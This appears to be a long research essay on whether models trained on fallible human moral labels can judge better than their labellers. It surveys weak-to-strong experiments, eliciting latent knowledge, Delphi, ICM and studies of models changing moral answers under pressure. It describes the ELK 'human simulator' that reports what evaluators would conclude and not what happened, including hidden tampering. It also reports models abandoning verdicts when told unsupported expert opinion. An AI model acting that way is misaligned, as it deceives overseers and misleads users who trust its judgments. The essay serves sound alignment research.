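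PGR has the same flaw. Suppose a weak supervisor matches the key in 91% of cases and is wrong in the rest, while the ceiling model, trained on the key, matches it in 99%. If the student is the better judge with separate mistakes, its PGR is (87 − 91) ÷ (99 − 91), or −0.5. A researcher would conclude that weak supervision had failed, although the student was right in 160 more cases than its supervisor.

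Removing people's labels from training does not solve this. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, argue that correct labels for moral questions are hard to construct because of biases and the number of competing moral frameworks. They therefore used a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the rest and none contradict each other. But to find out how good these labels were, they still compared them with human labels, including those in ETHICS. Consistency alone would not have been enough, because a thoroughgoing utilitarian and a strict Kantian can each be consistent on every case and still disagree about the promise.

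### What the OpenAI team assumes about values

Burns and colleagues hoped to use weak-to-strong training on a model that could then do alignment research, including on how to align models much smarter than itself. They list the assumptions behind this plan, two of which concern values, and say that these assumptions are not necessarily valid.

One assumption is that researchers can align such a model well enough to avoid egregiously catastrophic outcomes without first solving hard philosophical questions about human values or how to combine different people's values. This is plausible, because a catastrophe is wrong by every candidate standard. The majority, the experts and an ideal observer would all object to a model that sabotaged a power grid, and a moral realist would say they were right to object. Where the standards agree, a developer can use any of them. The assumption doesn't help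 with the promise, where the standards may disagree, or with deciding whose values should count when labellers in two countries give different answers. Avoiding catastrophe also requires much less than judging better than people do, so the plan could succeed completely without producing a better moral judge.

The other assumption is that the strong model already has the concept the researchers want (their example is honesty) and that the concept is natural enough to the model for them to draw it out. They also assume that the model applies the concept to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. This is close to the standard of full information and reflection. In effect, it assumes that what the model has learned from human text matches what people would conclude under ideal conditions. That might hold for honesty, although people disagree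 about white lies and tactful silences. It is much less certain for moral wrongness, because human text contains many standards of wrongness, and the one most natural to the model may only partly match what people would condemn on reflection.

### Later centuries as an answer key

If researchers can't consult ideally reflective people, they might use the judgments of later generations instead. Many people believe the abolition of slavery was moral progress. A method that could predict abolition from the values of 1700 might also predict what people will come to think of present practices.

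Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, *ProgressGym*, because they worried that models trained on today's values will entrench today's moral blind spots. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and divided it by century. They then further trained two sizes of the Llama 3 language model on each century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. To compare the models' values, they asked each one about dilemmas, principles and worldviews and summarised its answers as 19 numbers.

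One of their tests, PG-Predict, measures foresight. An AI system learns from the preferences of a stand-in for each century in turn, and its score depends on how closely its values resemble those of all the centuries, with later ones counting for more. For each of the nine centuries, the system gets credit for its closest match to that century or any later one. A system with exactly the values of the twenty-first century would earn full credit for all nine, while one with exactly those of the thirteenth would be sure of full credit only for the thirteenth.

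The best score was 31.7 out of 45, from a method that kept adjusting to the current century. The best method that projected past trends forward scored 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and report that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. One likely reason is that Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before they trained it on their historical text, so even its "thirteenth-century" version had been exposed to later ideas. This would also cast doubt on a good result, because a model that seemed to predict abolition might be reproducing what it had learned from modern text.

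Training models from scratch only on old text would fix this, but it would not fix the scoring. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because it makes no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. It doesn't specify which values are better, but it does assume that later values are better than earlier ones. In the texts they use, religion becomes more prominent until the sixteenth century and then declines sharply. If later values are better, people improved by becoming more religious and then improved again by becoming less religious. Anyone who thinks only one of these changes was progress is relying on some other standard.

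A more modest use of history would rely on a few verdicts that almost everyone now accepts. Researchers could train a model on text and moral labels from before 1750 and see whether it condemned slavery when most of its labellers did not. This test would assume that slavery is wrong, but it wouldn't require a whole moral theory. Success would show that the method can recover at least one conclusion that most of its labellers had missed. It would be weaker evidence about the future, partly because the old texts already contained arguments against slavery, and partly because the researchers would know which answer they were hoping for, which they would not know in the case of the promise.

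### Second thoughts as an answer key

Changes in one person's verdicts are easier to observe than changes over centuries. If people's later answers were usually more considered, a company could ask its labellers the same questions several times and use their last answers as the answer key.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied such changes using choices about kidney transplants. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including dependents, drinking, criminal record and expected years of life gained. Participants made 60 choices per session, in three to five sessions over at most two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

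The 404 people in the analysis changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, on average, depending on the question, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. If the labellers were equally inconsistent about promises, a model whose answers differed from one labeller's first answers 13% of the time might differ from them no more often than her own repeat answers would.

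The changes weren't purely random, since people were less consistent on questions they found hard and when they considered more features. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that about half the participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been working out what really mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better key. They may equally have been getting tired and paying attention only to whatever was easiest to compare, which would make the earlier answers better. The choices look the same either way, and the team concludes that choices alone cannot show which happened. The study covered only days and hypothetical patients, so it provides little evidence about the slower changes of mind that people make over years, but a longer record of choices would leave the same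 ambiguity.

Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Reasons can help identify some improvements in judgment without assuming which verdict is correct. If a labeller changes her mind about the promise because she learns that the father cut off his son over a false rumour, almost anyone would trust her new verdict more than her old one, but almost nobody would if she changed it at the end of a long shift. These judgments assume that informed and attentive verdicts are better than ignorant and tired ones. That is a modest version of the reflection standard, which a realist or a moderate relativist could also accept. It cannot settle a disagreement between two alert labellers who know the same facts but differ because one cares more about loyalty and the other about suffering. A company that called either of them the better judge would be taking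 a side between those values.

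## When the model learns the flaws in the labels

Suppose again that someone labels 1,000 cases of broken promises and gets 200 wrong, but now the mistakes follow a pattern. In all 200, an employer broke a promise to a migrant farm worker, and the labeller marked it "not wrong". A student model can learn that breaking a promise is wrong unless the other person has waived it or is a migrant farm worker. This rule matches all 1,000 labels and is right in 800 cases, so the student is as accurate as the labels. The correct rule conflicts with 200 labels, so training that rewards agreement with the labels will favour the prejudiced rule.

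The protections against random mistakes fail when the mistakes come from a prejudice. A student has to memorise 200 unrelated exceptions to fit 200 random mistakes, but it can fit all the prejudiced labels by adding one clause to the rule it learns. If nine labellers share the prejudice, a vote among them will repeat it. Lang and colleagues rely on neighbouring cases to correct a mistake, but here the cases most similar to a wrongly labelled one have wrong labels too.

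An *imitable error* is a supervisor's mistake that follows a pattern the student can learn. If a labeller gets careless late in her shift, the student can't learn that pattern because the descriptions don't include the time. Whether a mistake is imitable also depends on the student. A simple model that only counts words may miss the prejudice against farm workers if the descriptions never use the word "migrant". A larger model could work out who the victims are from a surname and a mention of the harvest, so a more capable student may be able to copy more of its supervisor's errors.

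Averaging can even make a prejudice worse. Suppose the labellers are divided and wrongly excuse the employer in only 120 of the 200 farm worker cases, while another 80 random mistakes fall among the other 800 cases. The labels are still 80% accurate. A student that gives similar cases the same answer will correct the 80 random mistakes, but follow the majority of labels on the farm worker cases and excuse the employer in all 200. The student is also 80% accurate, but all its mistakes are now against farm workers. If the labellers had excused the employer in only 80 of the 200 cases, averaging would have removed the prejudice.

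### The pessimistic argument

The example suggests a general argument against expecting models to improve on the moral judgment of the people who label their training data:

1. People often share moral errors, and these errors follow patterns.
2. A model trained on human writing can predict these errors.
3. A student learns the errors it can predict along with the correct labels.
4. The student will therefore inherit people's shared moral errors.

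History supports the first premise. For centuries, many people condemned theft and violence in general but made an exception when the victims were slaves. It is harder to say how common such errors are now. The wide agreement on the ETHICS labels doesn't settle the question, because people can agree and all be wrong. Anyone who takes the majority's verdict as the standard of moral truth has to reject the premise.

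The premise also leaves out many ordinary mistakes. Some of the changed answers that Keswani and colleagues observed in their kidney study probably came from inattention, and a student can average out mistakes of that kind. So even if the argument is sound, a student could still improve on its labellers by making fewer careless mistakes, though not where they share a prejudice.

Burns and colleagues accept something close to the second premise. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, so they warn that human errors may be easier to copy than those of a small model.

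They also warn that the student's pretraining data may already contain human answers to the test questions. When the questions are moral, this too supports the pessimist, because those answers would include the errors people share.

### Experiments on copying errors

The third premise is the easiest to test, and Burns and colleagues tested it by controlling what kind of mistakes the labels contained. One experiment used the same science questions and simple classifiers as their test of random mistakes, but the labels came from a supervisor that could use only some of the language model's features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly by ignoring the extra features. It gained very little, whereas random mistakes at the same rate had allowed a large gain. The student also agreed with the supervisor's labels far more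 often than those labels were correct, so it had copied many of the mistakes.

A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to the original supervisor's, so it had apparently removed the random mistakes and kept the supervisor's own. This is what the pessimist would expect from labellers who are both careless and prejudiced. The experiment used science questions and a student designed so that it could copy its supervisor, so it can't show how often moral labels produce this result.

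In a further test, the team made several sets of labels that were all as accurate as a real small model's but had different mistakes. In one set the mistakes were all on the longest questions, and in another they were on the questions about which the ceiling model was least confident. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students picked up the mistakes on long questions much faster than they picked up a real small model's mistakes, but when the mistakes were random, they often kept improving throughout training. The mistakes on long questions resemble the mistakes about farm workers because in each case all the errors share one recognisable feature. A company that knew only that its labels were 80% accurate could not predict how much its student would gain.

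In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" after each question, to match the small model's answer. They then asked the student what it thought.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

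The confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answers, still produced a real gain on several tasks, but the average gain almost disappeared. No company would put its labellers' verdicts into the prompt, so human prejudices should be harder to copy than labels supplied that way. They may still be easier to copy than a small model's mistakes, in which case the result for moral labels would fall between the two columns.

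Students also copied some mistakes in the ordinary experiments. Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it 80% of the time, so a student that agrees 88% of the time must have repeated its mistakes on at least 8% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a company training a moral judge would not have.

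Imbalance between groups can keep a student from improving on its supervisor even if nobody is prejudiced. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a supervisor that has seen few examples from a minority group, such as cows that aren't in a pasture. They prove, for a simplified model, that the student always improves on the supervisor given enough labels if the minority's share is the same in both training sets. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. The theory covers numerical predictions and the main experiments used images, but something similar might happen if labellers who had mostly thought about promises between neighbours had to judge thousands of promises to foreign workers.

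### Predicting a verdict instead of judging

A student that has learned to copy its labellers may be predicting whether they would call an act wrong, when they want to know whether it is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the camera will show. Its developers train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

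Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates the system's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers are the same when people judge the footage correctly, but differ if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistake.

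Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn, every system that performs optimally in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. No real student is optimal in all circumstances, so the theorem describes a limit, like the perfect imitation that Burns and colleagues expect from unlimited data. Friedl and colleagues also prove that even with flawless labels, a training method with no bias among equally successful systems may produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes on other kinds of cases.

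The second theorem matters for datasets like ETHICS, which leave out most contested cases. If every remaining label is correct, "it is wrong" and "most people would call it wrong" give the same answer throughout training, so we can't tell from the labels which one the student has learned. The two would differ only where most people are mistaken. When the student marks breaking the promise to the dying brother as "not wrong", it is not reproducing these labellers' answer, but it could still be predicting the answer of another group, such as hospital ethicists or the readers of an advice column.

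Christiano and colleagues argue that the system in the vault example must in some sense know about the tampering, since it could not otherwise predict what the camera will show. But they choose facts that aren't "philosophically fraught", and the argument is harder to make for moral questions. A language model can predict what people write about slavery if it knows what they believe about it, and it isn't obvious that it also needs to know whether slavery is wrong. Some moral realists would reply that the injustice of slavery helps explain why people rebelled against it, so a good model of history would have to represent that injustice. If they are wrong, the model may have no moral knowledge beyond its knowledge of what people think and how they argue.

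How bad it is to simulate people depends on the standard of moral truth. If the majority is always right, a model that predicts the majority perfectly is a perfect judge. If the standard is what people would conclude on reflection, developers would want the model to simulate people who are better informed and more thoughtful than the labellers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that could be adapted to this. It trains a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, specifying which standard applies to each, and then asks for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. On moral questions, developers could rank labels by how rested and well informed the labellers were. This should help if the rested, well-informed labellers are less prejudiced than the others. If they are just as prejudiced, the training data would give no evidence that an ideal judge would be any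 different.

### Larger students and the critics in the text

One reply to the pessimist is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this even though the training rewarded agreement with the supervisor and the larger students had more capacity to memorise. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

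This is evidence against the third premise, but the supervisors were small models. Small models make mistakes because they lack ability, perhaps by missing a negation, and these mistakes may be hard for a large model to reproduce because they resemble nothing it learned in pretraining. But people's prejudices appear throughout the pretraining text, so larger students might copy human labellers' prejudices better than smaller students do, which would reverse the trend.

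Another reply relies on that same text. People have written against most of the prejudices that other people have defended, so training text that includes excuses for slavery also includes abolitionist arguments. The model should therefore have learned both the plain rule about promises and the one with an exception for farm workers, and the labels only have to bring out the better one.

Prejudiced labels are likely to bring out the worse rule. Under the mixture model of Somerstep and colleagues, in which examples raise or lower the probability of concepts the student already has, even a strong initial preference for the plain rule can disappear quickly. Suppose pretraining has made the plain rule 1,000 times as probable as the prejudiced one, and 5% of labels under either rule are random mistakes. A label that excuses an employer for cheating a farm worker is then 19 times as probable under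 the prejudiced rule (0.95 against 0.05). Three such labels shift the odds by a factor of 6,859, making the prejudiced rule more probable. But each label that condemns the employer shifts the odds back by a factor of 19, so if the labellers are evenly divided, their labels cancel out and the student keeps its initial preference. The critics in the text should therefore help most where the labellers disagree among themselves.

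A student that gives the prejudiced answer may still contain the better rule. Burns and colleagues cite Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that training on biased labels can make a model's outputs very biased while the intended concept remains easy to read from its internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) discusses whether a model that can answer as either a truthful or an untruthful character contains the truthful character's knowledge all the time, or only when that character is answering. If the knowledge is always present, researchers could hope to find the unprejudiced verdict inside the student. They would still need some correct labels, or another way to recognise which verdict inside it was better.

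Developers could avoid relying on the labels by giving more weight to the student's own confidence. The confidence loss does this, as does Liu and colleagues' remedy, which retrains the student on the cases where it is most confident. Their remedy worked consistently on image benchmarks, where confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy. But on moral questions, the student's confidence comes largely from the same human writing that contains the prejudices. It will probably be highest where nearly all the writing agrees, including on errors that almost nobody has yet criticised, and reinforcing that confidence will make those errors harder to correct. The reply about critics is therefore most convincing for prejudices that people have already learned to recognise.

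Better labels would avoid this problem, and Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to get them. One is to have an AI critic point out how a labeller might be mistaken, so that she can decline to answer when she is unsure. Another is to find the few labels that influence the student unusually strongly and recheck them. These suggestions suit a vault, where careful people can keep mistakes very rare. By their estimate, a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The moral labels in the example are wrong one time in five, and 200 labels with the same prejudice would not stand out the way a few odd ones might.

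Their advice to use people who are likely to make different mistakes is more promising for moral questions. They would train several reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A company could similarly train one student on labels from employers and another on labels from farm workers, and have people review every case where the two disagree. The disagreements would draw attention to the 200 cases that a student trained on the employers' labels would have missed, though they wouldn't show which student was right. Errors that both groups share would still go unnoticed.

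## What experiments on moral tasks have found

To measure how many of people's moral errors a strong model copies, an ideal experiment would train the model on moral labels from fallible people and score it against better answers than theirs. The closest existing experiments each leave out part of this, usually the better answers.

Burns and colleagues took four of their 22 language datasets from the parts of ETHICS on justice, deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. They hid the names of the datasets in their plots, so readers can't tell how the student did on the moral tasks. With the confidence loss, the median PGR across all 22 datasets was nearly 80%, but it could be that high even if the student recovered nothing on the four moral ones. Separate results for those four would also have been limited evidence about human labels, because the supervisor was a small model, whose mistakes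 are unlikely to resemble people's prejudices.

### Delphi

In an earlier project, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built a model called Delphi by taking a language model that already specialised in common-sense questions and training it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers on everyday situations. They reported the work in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and later published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

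Delphi can take account of context. It outputs that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is fine, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. On situations outside its training data, its judgments matched the crowd's 92.8% of the time. The figure for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, was 60.2%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach models morality explicitly.

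When the team put Delphi online, the public sent it more than four million queries and soon found its weak points. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist or pro-genocidal outputs, and the website carried a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

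People also disagreed about how to interpret Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as predicting people's ethical judgments, so "It's wrong" means something like "people would say it's wrong". But they also call the Norm Bank a moral textbook and write of teaching machines a moral sense, and a user who reads "It's wrong" will naturally take it as a verdict. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics objected to the team's using a method for learning descriptive ethics, which concerns what people think, to pursue normative ethics, which concerns what people should do. Jiang and colleagues partly accept this objection. They present Delphi as one half of a method from Rawls, in which people's judgments suggest general principles and the principles then correct some of the judgments. Delphi lacks the principles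 needed for that correction.

On either reading, the 92.8% can't be evidence that Delphi judges better than the crowd, because the crowd also supplied the answers used to score it. The figure is more like the strong ceiling in the three-step experiment.

Liu and colleagues also doubt that this kind of training teaches a model much about cases unlike those it has seen. They trained an older language model, BERT, to name the moral concern behind a situation, such as fairness or respect for authority. Situations with the same concern may have little else in common. In one of their datasets, kicking a boy out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed both count as offences against authority. As they increased the number of training examples to 210,000, BERT became nearly perfect at telling positive statements from negative ones, a task they used for comparison.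 Its accuracy at naming moral concerns did not improve on one dataset and barely improved on the other.

This is a problem for averaging out errors, because a student that groups cases by wording may group the promise to the dying brother with other stories about wills and hospitals rather than with morally similar promises. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may group cases better.

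### Weak supervisors for safety, toxicity and fairness

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) ran the three-step experiment on tasks closer to developers' ethical concerns. They used GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2, all old models by then. In the safety task, the model had to tell 6,421 unsafe prompts from 5,047 safe ones. In the toxicity task, it continued a piece of web text, and an automated scorer rated the continuation's toxicity (lower is better).

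| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Safety, with several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The students did better than their supervisors, but on safety they recovered less than a fifth of the gap. Voting raised the scores slightly, but it helped the supervisors more than the student, so the share of the gap recovered (PGR) fell. Ye and colleagues nevertheless describe voting as a significant improvement. For toxicity, the student recovered 0.63 of the gap by their formula. The PGR of 0.373 they print is the share that remained. In one safety example, neither the supervisor nor the student recognised an unsafe prompt, and both answered it.

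Their legal reasoning task required the model to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. They report a noticeable gain here too, but the task tests careful reading more than moral judgment. As in the OpenAI study, all the supervisors were small models, so the results are little evidence of whether a student would copy people's prejudices.

Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Trust*, studied fairness, robustness and privacy instead of accuracy. They used regularization, which adds a term to the training objective to push a model towards a desired property. When they regularized both the supervisor and the student that learned from its labels, fairness improved significantly, as did robustness to inputs designed to fool the model and to inputs unlike its training data. They found no sign that privacy improved.

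The fairness result is encouraging for a company with prejudiced labellers, but someone has to define fairness before a training objective can reward it. If the company knew that its labellers excused employers who broke promises to migrant farm workers, it could penalise the student for treating those cases differently, but this would not help with a prejudice that nobody thought to look for.

### Moral labels without a supervisor

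If a model already has the right moral concept from pretraining, it may not need anyone's labels. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, is a way of trying this out. A separate team introduced the method in 2025, and Alizadeh and colleagues describe how it works. A pretrained model labels a set of cases by searching for the labels that fit together best:

1. Give a few cases random labels.
2. Choose another case, or one that already has a label, and propose a label for it.
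3. If the new label contradicts another, for example because A is now better than B and B better than A, replace the pair with a consistent one.
4. Score the whole set of labels.
5. Keep the change if the score has gone up. If it has gone down, keep the change only occasionally, so that the search doesn't settle too early on a poor set.
6. When the search is over, fine-tune the model on the labels it has found.

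The score in step 4 is:

score = sum over cases of log P(label | case, all the other labelled cases) − penalty for contradictions

Suppose the set consists of four broken promises, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 when shown the other three. The score is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If the search flips one label so that it no longer fits the pattern, the model might assign that label a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.7 each. The score drops to ln 0.1 + 3 × ln 0.7, or about −3.4, so the search would usually undo the change.

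ICM's score is highest when the labels follow whatever pattern makes them easiest for the model to predict from one another, whether or not that pattern has to do with right and wrong. This is why ICM seems to work only for concepts that are already salient to the model.

Alizadeh and colleagues tried ICM on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On about 2,000 items from the Norm Bank, its labels agreed with the crowd's at least 81% of the time for every model. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, had done only slightly better than chance when simply asked for answers. ICM also did better than the chat versions of the same models, and three of the four models did slightly better after training on their own labels than after training on human ones. Jiang and colleagues had concluded from GPT-3's poor score that models need to be taught morality, but these results suggest that a better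 method of eliciting their answers may be enough.

The gains on ETHICS depended on the kind of question. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement with the answer key rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense items and from about 58% to 80% on deontology and justice items, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian items. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the small utilitarian gain to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but the utilitarian labels only record which of two experiences is more pleasant. In one item, someone plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles every time he gets caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Choosing between these takes no elaborate weighing of consequences. ICM may instead have trouble with close judgments of taste. OpenAI's student models also did badly at predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer.

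The team then used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a first reward model on those, and used that model to label the rest of a set of about 199,000. The final reward model agreed with the crowd on 71.3% to 75.4% of test items, close to the result for a reward model trained on human labels. So ICM can replace a great deal of paid labelling, at least where the aim is to predict what a crowd would say.

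### A test for prejudice

Alizadeh and colleagues also used a human-rights test that Jiang and colleagues devised for Delphi. It combines 38 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gives 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". The pretrained models failed to affirm 11.97% of the claims, the chat versions 9.85%, and ICM 4.1%. ICM helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

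All the models made fewer errors on claims that a group *should have* a right than on claims that it *has* one. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that models have learned people's aspirations against bias. Another explanation is that "has the right" can be a factual claim. A model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their own country may be describing their legal position accurately, but the test counts its answer as a moral error. To be scored as correct, a model must also deny that refugees are "arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", although some of them are.

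ICM may do well on this test partly because it favours uniform labels. The expected answer to each statement is the same for all 213 groups, and if a model gives every group the same answer, its labels are easy to predict from one another. Favouring uniform labels could correct some prejudices. If a model occasionally excused employers for cheating farm workers, ICM might remove the exception. It would be unlikely to do so if the model always excused them, because the exception would then be as predictable as the rule.

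Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but their results support only the narrower claim that a model can arrive at most of the crowd's answers without seeing the crowd's labels. Conventional moral judgments are common in the text these models learned from, so the most coherent set of labels may simply be conventional morality. A model with real moral insight could get the same score as one that had only absorbed common opinion, especially on ETHICS, which leaves out most disputed cases.

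The models may also have seen some ETHICS items and their labels during pretraining, because the dataset has been public since 2020. On commonsense items, Mistral-7B's agreement with the answer key rose from 67% to 96%, which is higher than the agreement of the workers in India who relabelled similar items.

ICM removes one source of error, because prejudiced labellers can't mislead a model that never sees their labels. But the prejudices in the pretraining text remain, and there are no labellers whose disagreements could alert anyone to a problem. In the case of the promise to the dying brother, ICM would produce whichever verdict best fitted the model's verdicts on other promises.

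### Answers that change under pressure

People have little reason to rely on a model's verdict if a passing remark can change it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested this on nine models, from small versions of Llama to GPT-4o, using 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two possible answers. Before each question, they inserted a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents had chosen a particular option. Half the notes were helpful, meaning they pointed to the answer in the key, and half were misleading. The averages below are for the most strongly worded notes.

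| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the key before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Matching answers that changed after a misleading note | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Other answers that changed after a helpful note | 40.2% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, the models moved towards the right answer more readily than away from it. GPT-4o abandoned 6.4% of its correct answers and corrected 20.9% of its wrong ones. Models with more factual knowledge were also better at resisting misleading notes about facts, but not misleading notes about morality. On moral questions, helpful and misleading notes worked about equally well. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

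The models' accuracy before they saw any note undermines this conclusion. They matched the moral key 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If a model matches the key only by chance, its "right" and "wrong" answers don't really differ, so notes should change both equally often. Kim and Flanigan's main result would then follow from the chance-level accuracy and would not be evidence about moral pressure.

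The chance-level accuracy is suspicious. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, although much weaker models in the ICM study did better on most parts of the same benchmark, even without ICM. Kim and Flanigan repeated their analysis on the moral questions that at least seven of the nine models answered alike. By their counts, the answers still matched the key only about 51% of the time. Models that agree this much but match the key only about as often as chance are probably not answering the question that the labels record. Something may have gone wrong when the researchers turned the items into two-option questions.

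The number of changed answers is still informative because it doesn't depend on the answer key. On average, a note that gave no reasons reversed more than a third of the moral answers. GPT-4o changed its answer about 14% of the time and GPT-4o-mini more than 60%. Telling the models not to follow outside opinion lowered the average to about 17%, but having them reason briefly before answering raised it to about 51%. When GPT-4o could reason at length about a moral question, misleading notes from supposed experts changed 56% of its answers that had matched the key, compared with about 10% when it answered directly. The models often used the note in their reasoning. One, for example, argued that staying up late to help one's boss is commonly accepted and therefore morally acceptable.

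These notes are a form of pure moral testimony, so the models were deferring to others on moral questions. Suppose a labeller tells the model that her priest considers the promise binding, then asks for its verdict. The model may repeat the priest's opinion, and if she accepts it because she trusts the model, she will be deferring to her priest without knowing it. It is unclear how likely this is with current models, since the strongest model in the experiment, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

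### Rewarding good arguments

A model with good reasons for its verdicts might be harder to sway and more often right. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to produce such a model by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small Gemma model then wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as Kant's or utilitarianism. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded those that won, so it needed no answer key.

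| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options appear in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and depended less on the order of the options. It wrote "must" and "should" far more often and "because" and "though" less often. But on the three measures more closely related to being right, it did about the same or slightly worse. In over 40% of everyday conflicts, it still agreed with whoever told the story, for example with the wife when she told it and with the husband when he did.

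The logic solver could establish that two duties conflicted but not which mattered more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues give the example of whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, which is the same question the student and the labellers disagree about in the case of the dying brother. The training left this to the model's own judgment of which arguments were good, so it could make the model more confident in its answer without giving it any new information about which duty mattered more.

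The study used one small model, trained once in each set-up, and accuracy on the fables fell by only three percentage points. Choosing the moral of a fable is also partly a test of reading. But two variations on the training produced the same pattern. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt made it even more consistent, and only 2.1% of its verdicts changed with the order of the options. It also sided with the narrator less often, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

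ICM rewards a different kind of consistency, between verdicts on different cases, and it did bring models closer to the crowd's answers. Alizadeh and colleagues could tell only because they had those answers for comparison. A company without an answer key might see its model become more consistent without being able to tell whether the model's judgment was also improving.

### Frontier models

The philosopher Seth Lazar is much more positive in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He thinks the best current models probably reason about moral questions better than the median person. Because there is no answer key, he judges a model's competence by whether its answers are well reasoned and fall within the range that a society with many moral outlooks can accept, rather than by whether they are right. His evidence comes largely from his own research group, and OpenAI has funded some of his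 work.

In one experiment, the group had models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. The lists stayed much the same when the group added irrelevant detail to the cases or placed them in an unrelated chat. This is compatible with what Kim and Flanigan found, because a model may ignore irrelevant detail and still give way when someone tells it what experts think. Lazar says his group has not tested that kind of pressure in much depth.

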